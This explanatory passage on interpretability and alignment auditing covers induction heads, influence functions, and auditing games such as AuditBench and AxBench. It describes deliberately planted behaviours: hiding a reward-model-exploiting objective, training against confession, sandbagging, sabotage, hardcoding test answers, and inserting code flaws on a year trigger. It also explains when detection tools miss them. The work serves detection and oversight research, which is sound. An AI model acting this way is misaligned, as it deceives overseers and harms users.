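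Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. Attention finds relevant positions by comparing a list of numbers at each position, called a key, with what the head is searching for. In an ordinary one-layer model, a key has no information about the previous token. They mixed that information in:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is much stronger evidence than the matching dates. It shows that one-layer models had failed to develop in-context learning because they lacked access to the previous token, although Olsson and colleagues consider it weak evidence about what large models rely on.

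*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether induction heads need help from other parts to form. It uses 19 numbers to describe a small transformer. Three of them grow large during training and together act as an induction head. Blocking the other 16 did not stop the head from forming, and slightly sped it up.

The opposite experiment makes induction heads less useful. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained one billion-weight model in the ordinary way and another with a method called HAPAX. HAPAX ignores the loss on any token the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier pair, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Partway through training, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of random repeated sequences and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, whose training ignored the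 loss on the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the HAPAX model's low score.

They then gave the two main models tasks that copying can't solve. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". If the ability to learn such tasks from examples depended on induction heads forming suddenly, the HAPAX model should have done much worse.

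| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer may also appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Both models acquired this ability at about the same time, although the HAPAX model had no sudden phase change. The HAPAX model still had some induction heads, but fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment can't show that they are unnecessary. The main comparison also uses only one training run of each kind. Still, the result makes it unlikely that all in-context learning requires the phase change.

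The experiment also casts doubt on the original measure. When Şahin and colleagues compared the 500th and 50th tokens using only tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared even in the ordinary model. The 2022 score therefore mostly measured copying. Since induction heads are defined by copying, it is less surprising that the score improved suddenly when they appeared.

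### If an example had been absent

HAPAX changed the effect of almost a third of the tokens, whereas *training-data attribution* is an attempt to work out how a model's behaviour would differ if a single example had been absent from the training data. Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers use an approximation called an *influence function*.

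Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. We now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε in that average. The minimum moves slightly, and any quantity M that depends on the weights changes at the rate

influence of z on M = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) lists how the loss on z responds to small changes in each weight, and ∇M does the same for M. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, appears because an example can shift the weights further in directions where the loss is flat. Removing z corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

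A model with one weight w, which predicts w for every input, shows how well this approximation works. Its training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)². The best w is the average, 3. For the example 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the influence on w is 3. Removing the example should therefore change w by 3 × (−⅓) = −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives w = 1.5, so the approximation gets the direction right but gives only two-thirds of the true change. With 1,000 examples, the same calculation would give 99.9% of it.

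Neural networks cause worse problems because training usually stops before the weights reach a minimum, and very flat directions can make H⁻¹ enormous or undefined. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers therefore replace H with a related table and add a small constant to it, which keeps the weights from moving too far. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that the new estimates closely match how the finished model would change if we adjusted it for one example while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. This is different from training a model without the example, so the estimates may not match a model trained that way.

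Another approach, datamodels, retrains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a weighted sum that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. TRAK achieves similar quality with only a few trained models. But a weighted sum assumes that the effects of examples add up, which can be badly wrong. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, adding one person's private details to the training data made a model memorise other people's details roughly 7.5 times as much.

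Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training texts that contributed most to forming induction heads in four small language models, the largest with 160 million weights. They repeated the relevant part of training without the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total. The heads formed more slowly or later, while leaving out the same number of random texts made almost no difference. Repeating the influential texts made the heads form faster. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as computer markup and strings of nonsense.

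This confirms that the scores can identify a group of texts that matters, but it doesn't test the estimate for any single text. The induction heads also ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential texts. Even when training ignored a random 95% of the texts, induction scores still rose. Without one of these texts, the heads would most likely have formed very slightly later.

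Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which they regard as causal evidence that it depends on them. Their experiment shows that the data affected both, but repetitive text might also teach a model to use context in ways that don't involve induction heads. HAPAX tests the dependence more directly because it removes the reward for copying without removing the text.

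Experiments of this kind are rare at larger scales because they are expensive. Barez and colleagues describe one exception, a 2026 study in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered data. The models trained without texts related to biological hazards did not acquire the knowledge those texts contained.

### What a history leaves out

Most developers of leading models release neither checkpoints nor training data, so outsiders can't study how these models learned. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models have public weights and are much harder to fine-tune than similar models, but Barez and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training procedure responsible. Researchers can experiment on the finished weights, but they can't examine earlier stages of training to find out what made the models hard to fine-tune.

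Even a complete history can mislead people about what a part of a network does now. Xu found that about two-thirds of a model's final induction heads were already present within the first 0.3–2% of training, but only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both. The first figure alone could make the circuit seem more stable than it was, because it leaves out early heads that later dropped out. For example, if the early circuit has ten heads, the final one has six, and they share four, the early circuit contains two-thirds of the final heads, but only four of the twelve heads belong to both.

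Some of the early induction heads later became attention sinks, and removing them from the finished model no longer affected its ability to continue patterns. Others came to detect repeated tokens and no longer passed Xu's test for induction heads, but removing them still made the model worse at continuing patterns.

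## Trials in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers who trace a circuit, or work out when it formed, rarely have an independent way to check their explanation, because nobody knows beforehand how the network works. To create a case where the answer is known, researchers can deliberately put a property into a network and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. If some of these people can read the network's activations and others can see only its outputs, comparing their results also shows how much access to the activations helps.

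Suppose someone secretly adds a third hidden neuron to network A:

r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 10r(x₁ − 1.9)

The new neuron is active only when the first input exceeds 1.9. If both inputs are chosen at random between 0 and 2, this happens 5% of the time. A tester who tries 20 random pairs has a 36% chance of missing the change, and one who tries 100 has a 0.6% chance. Anyone who reads the weights will immediately see a neuron that isn't needed to compute exclusive or. Neither method is this easy in a large model, so researchers have to find out by experiment which works better.

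Researchers call a network with a planted property a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for research. They call a contest to find the property an *auditing game*.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

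The planted objective was for the model to exploit biases in *reward models* and hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning, in place of human judges. They can have biases such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. First, the model learned from artificial documents that described 52 such biases. Fine-tuning then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of them. In the replication, it came to exploit those five more often too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. In the last stage, another language model tried to get it to confess, and training favoured replies that revealed nothing.

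Three successes among four teams can't show which tools mattered, because auditors also differ in skill. People can't play the same game twice, since they know the answer after the first time. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, AI agents played it instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. However, it had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new one.

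Internal methods helped with this model, but an auditor could have got a first lead without them. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a third-person text about an AI assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. If the continuations are independent, 20 of them have a 91% chance of containing at least one clue.

In the replication, which used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, that trick revealed almost nothing after the last stage of training. The team found a sparse autoencoder feature that became active when a reply exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the documents describing the biases. But the team already knew the objective when it picked this feature from the 20 most active. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific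 text, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have ignored it. The team did not run an auditing game to test this.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on documents that described it or on conversations that displayed it. They also used two methods to stop the model from confessing. Both trained it on evasive replies, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training gave 56 models.

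The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made up to ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. Here are the success rates over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Needs access to internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|
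| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | no | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same help | no | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

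Each tool had 16 attempts on each model, or 896 in total, so the gap between 58.0% and 35.5% is unlikely to be luck. However, the attempts cover only one base model and 14 behaviours, so it is less certain that the ranking would hold for others.

Five of the tools read or changed activations, and how much they helped depended on the model's training. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations.

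A tool can help without being necessary, as shown by a behaviour that involved criticising proposed AI regulations. On one version of the model with this behaviour, Haiku found it in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With a tool that answers questions about activations, Haiku succeeded in 14 attempts, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two methods that use only outputs. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped Haiku find this, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model write the user's next message. In these messages, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic, and Haiku followed this up.

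These scores depend on both how well Haiku used a tool and what information the tool provided. In two-thirds of the attempts where Haiku had the plain-text technique without help, it never tried the technique. In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but Haiku asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so the ranking could change as auditors improve. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and Haiku wasted effort on these false leads.

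### Finding saboteurs and deliberate failures

Other trials used people as auditors or tested different kinds of planted property. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models trained to do badly on tests on purpose. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the models in this trial. This does not show that internal methods would have been enough, because the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes only after the game, when they knew the answers. With ten models and one auditing team, they also could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

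The result was better in a trial where the models had no training in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and cleared both normal models. The normal models matter because an auditor who accused every model would also find all the saboteurs. Still, someone who knew that three of the five were saboteurs and picked three at random would get this result one time in ten.

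The software around a model can also reveal a planted flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws in medical prediction models by sending them queries. To guard against such leaks, the researchers checked that each flawed model answered in the same format as its clean counterpart, and they looked through the record for queries that tried to inspect the software rather than the model. They also gave Astra the weights of two networks, but both were clean, so this comparison can't show whether reading weights helps to find a planted flaw.

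### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Auditors have to discover what they are looking for. An easier test is to name a concept and compare how well different methods detect it in a text or make a model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests for 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and other texts served as counterexamples. Most of the methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept.

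The simplest method that uses activations is *difference in means*. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and treats the result as the concept's direction. For example, if the concept is "exactly one input is 1" in the original network A, the average hidden activations are (1, 0) with the concept and (1, 0.5) without it, so the direction is (0, −0.5).

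To detect the concept, we multiply an input's activations by this direction and add up the results. This gives 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is higher than the −0.5 for (1, 1) but the same as the 0 for (0, 0). The detection score is the chance that an input with the concept ranks above one without it, counting a tie as half, so here it is 0.75. To steer, we add the direction to the activations. Doing this at (0, 0) or (1, 1) changes A's output from 0 to 1, so the direction steers perfectly even though it detects the concept imperfectly. The opposite can also happen. The neuron in the earlier example tracks a property perfectly but can't steer the output, because its outgoing weight is 0.

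In AxBench, another language model judged the steered texts. It gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. The averages for both contests were:

| Method | Detecting (chance is 0.5) | Steering (maximum is 2) |
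|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with labels used to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

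Sparse autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Much of the problem in detection was choosing the right feature, since using labels to choose it raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scores about the same and requires no access to the model. Choosing a feature that was better at detection also didn't improve steering. The gap between the two tasks was clearest for probes, which were among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

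Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of the autoencoder features were partly to blame for the poor results. Automatic labelling tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas, so a feature may have done badly because its label was wrong. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a better procedure for choosing and labelling features brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA at steering, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original comparison. The new procedure also relies on labels, which sparse autoencoders had been attractive partly for not needing.

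Another defence is that AxBench tests something sparse autoencoders were not mainly meant to do. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, but an auditor may not know what to look for, and a sparse autoencoder can suggest possibilities. This is a fair objection to using AxBench as a measure of discovery, but AuditBench does test discovery, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit there on average, despite their success with the model that criticised AI regulation.

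### Explaining a particular answer

A high score for detecting or steering does not measure how well a method explains a model's behaviour, and AxBench does not test this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) scored explanations by whether they help someone predict how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt changed. They used behaviours that nobody had planted.

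In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the function didn't use them that way. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 replies. The researchers could therefore tell that the misleading names were a cause of the error without looking inside the model.

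The researchers had an AI agent run thousands of such investigations. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Renaming the inputs changed the frequency by 83 points, so the right answer for that edit was "yes".

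Opus's predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a model that answers questions about activations, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI or Google gave the same result. The tools improved some predictions but worsened about as many. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

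The test excluded activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could use them might have come close to running the experiment itself. The choice of edits may also have favoured predicting from the conversation alone. An AI agent proposed the edits after reading the prompts and replies, so they probably cover few causes that leave no trace in the text, which is where internal evidence should help most.

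*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests closer to what auditors want to know. One checks whether the tool can reveal that a model represents a statement as something it has made up. Another checks whether the tool can distinguish errors caused by a misleading hint from other errors. Such tests could show that a tool is useful for some explanations even if it doesn't improve predictions in general.

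### Planted properties may be easier to find

The three tools that didn't help in the study by Karvonen and colleagues had all helped auditors find planted behaviours. This comparison alone can't show that planted behaviours are easier to find, because the two kinds of trial also involve different tasks, but there are good reasons to expect that they are.

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that this changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. A behaviour that emerges gradually from varied training may be spread more widely. The training documents can also leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that auditors could often discover a planted false fact by asking the model if it had any surprising beliefs, because the documents had described the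 fact as surprising. That question would probably not reveal a false belief that a model picked up from ordinary text.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check that the planted behaviour is present, that the model remains as capable as before, and that neither its writing nor its activations look obviously unnatural on ordinary prompts. Earlier work often left out the last two checks. For instance, the 2025 exercise with the hidden objective reported how often the model showed its behaviour but not whether its activations still looked natural.

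Some planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers have trained the models not to confess. A model that acquired a bad behaviour naturally may have no tendency to hide it. Training against confession makes detection harder for auditors who rely on outputs, while narrow fine-tuning makes it easier for those who read activations. Even so, the best tools in AuditBench used only outputs. But their advantage came mostly from models trained on documents, and plain-text continuation suits such models because it resembles their training text.

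Biologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They release some tagged fish, see what share of them they catch later, and assume they caught the same share of the untagged fish. Anthropic's automated testing agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. If an audit with that success rate found three natural problems in a model, we might estimate that there were about four (3/0.7) and that it had missed one. If natural problems were half as likely to be found, the estimate would be nearly nine (3/0.35), with about six missed. We cannot tell from the trial with planted behaviours which estimate is closer.

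### When internal evidence adds something

Barez and colleagues point out that much interpretability research relies on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer. They recommend behavioural tests for quick, broad screening and for deciding what to study more closely. Internal analysis takes more computation and researcher time. They consider it most necessary for identifying intentions that aren't visible in a model's outputs, establishing how a behaviour arises, verifying that a model lacks a capability, and providing guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs.

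The best support for the first item is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the second behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Later, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe on the activations could detect whether the trigger was working, with a score above 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the behaviour. But the probe did not remove the behaviour, which the researchers had planted, and the AuditBench results give reason not to assume that finding hidden behaviours always requires internal methods.

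Verifying that a model lacks a capability is harder, because failures in behavioural tests may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. An internal analysis could do better if it covered everything the model might use, but the circuits researchers find usually account for only part of a behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits also explain one token at a time, whereas a harmful plan might unfold over thousands.

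### How much understanding to aim for

Barez and colleagues describe a split among researchers over how complete an explanation has to be. In 2025, Nanda's group at Google DeepMind argued for judging internal tools by their usefulness on concrete tasks, even if the model as a whole remains poorly understood. The main advantage of this approach is that it exposes mistakes that plausible explanations can hide. Sparse autoencoder features had impressed people for over a year before AxBench compared them with word counts. The approach also lets researchers use a probe to detect the 2024 trigger now, without waiting for a full account of how the model writes code. Its weakness is that a task is only a stand-in for what people care about, as the same tools' failure on natural behaviours suggests.

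Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, argued in the same year for aiming at a complete causal account, even at great expense. The altered version of network A shows why such an account would be valuable, though not that anyone can achieve it. Someone who understood the network's first two hidden neurons but overlooked the third would predict its output correctly for 95% of inputs, but would be wrong about the part that somebody had planted. To rule out such surprises, a person has to account for every part. Researchers have come close to this for a small network that does modular addition, but not for any large language model.

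Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted in 2025 that people can compress the mechanisms of such complex systems into terms they can grasp. Their doubt rests on how much detail a model has to store, as does Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons. A model that has memorised the answers to a billion unrelated yes-or-no questions contains at least a billion bits of information, or 125 megabytes. No description that reproduces all its answers can be shorter than that.

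This limit applies to the stored answers, but not necessarily to the procedure that looks them up. A person can understand how a phone book works without knowing any of the numbers, and researchers could similarly hope to understand how a model retrieves facts without listing them all. That would be enough for many purposes, but not for an auditor who suspects that one of the stored facts is wrong, because understanding how a model retrieves facts doesn't reveal which ones are false.
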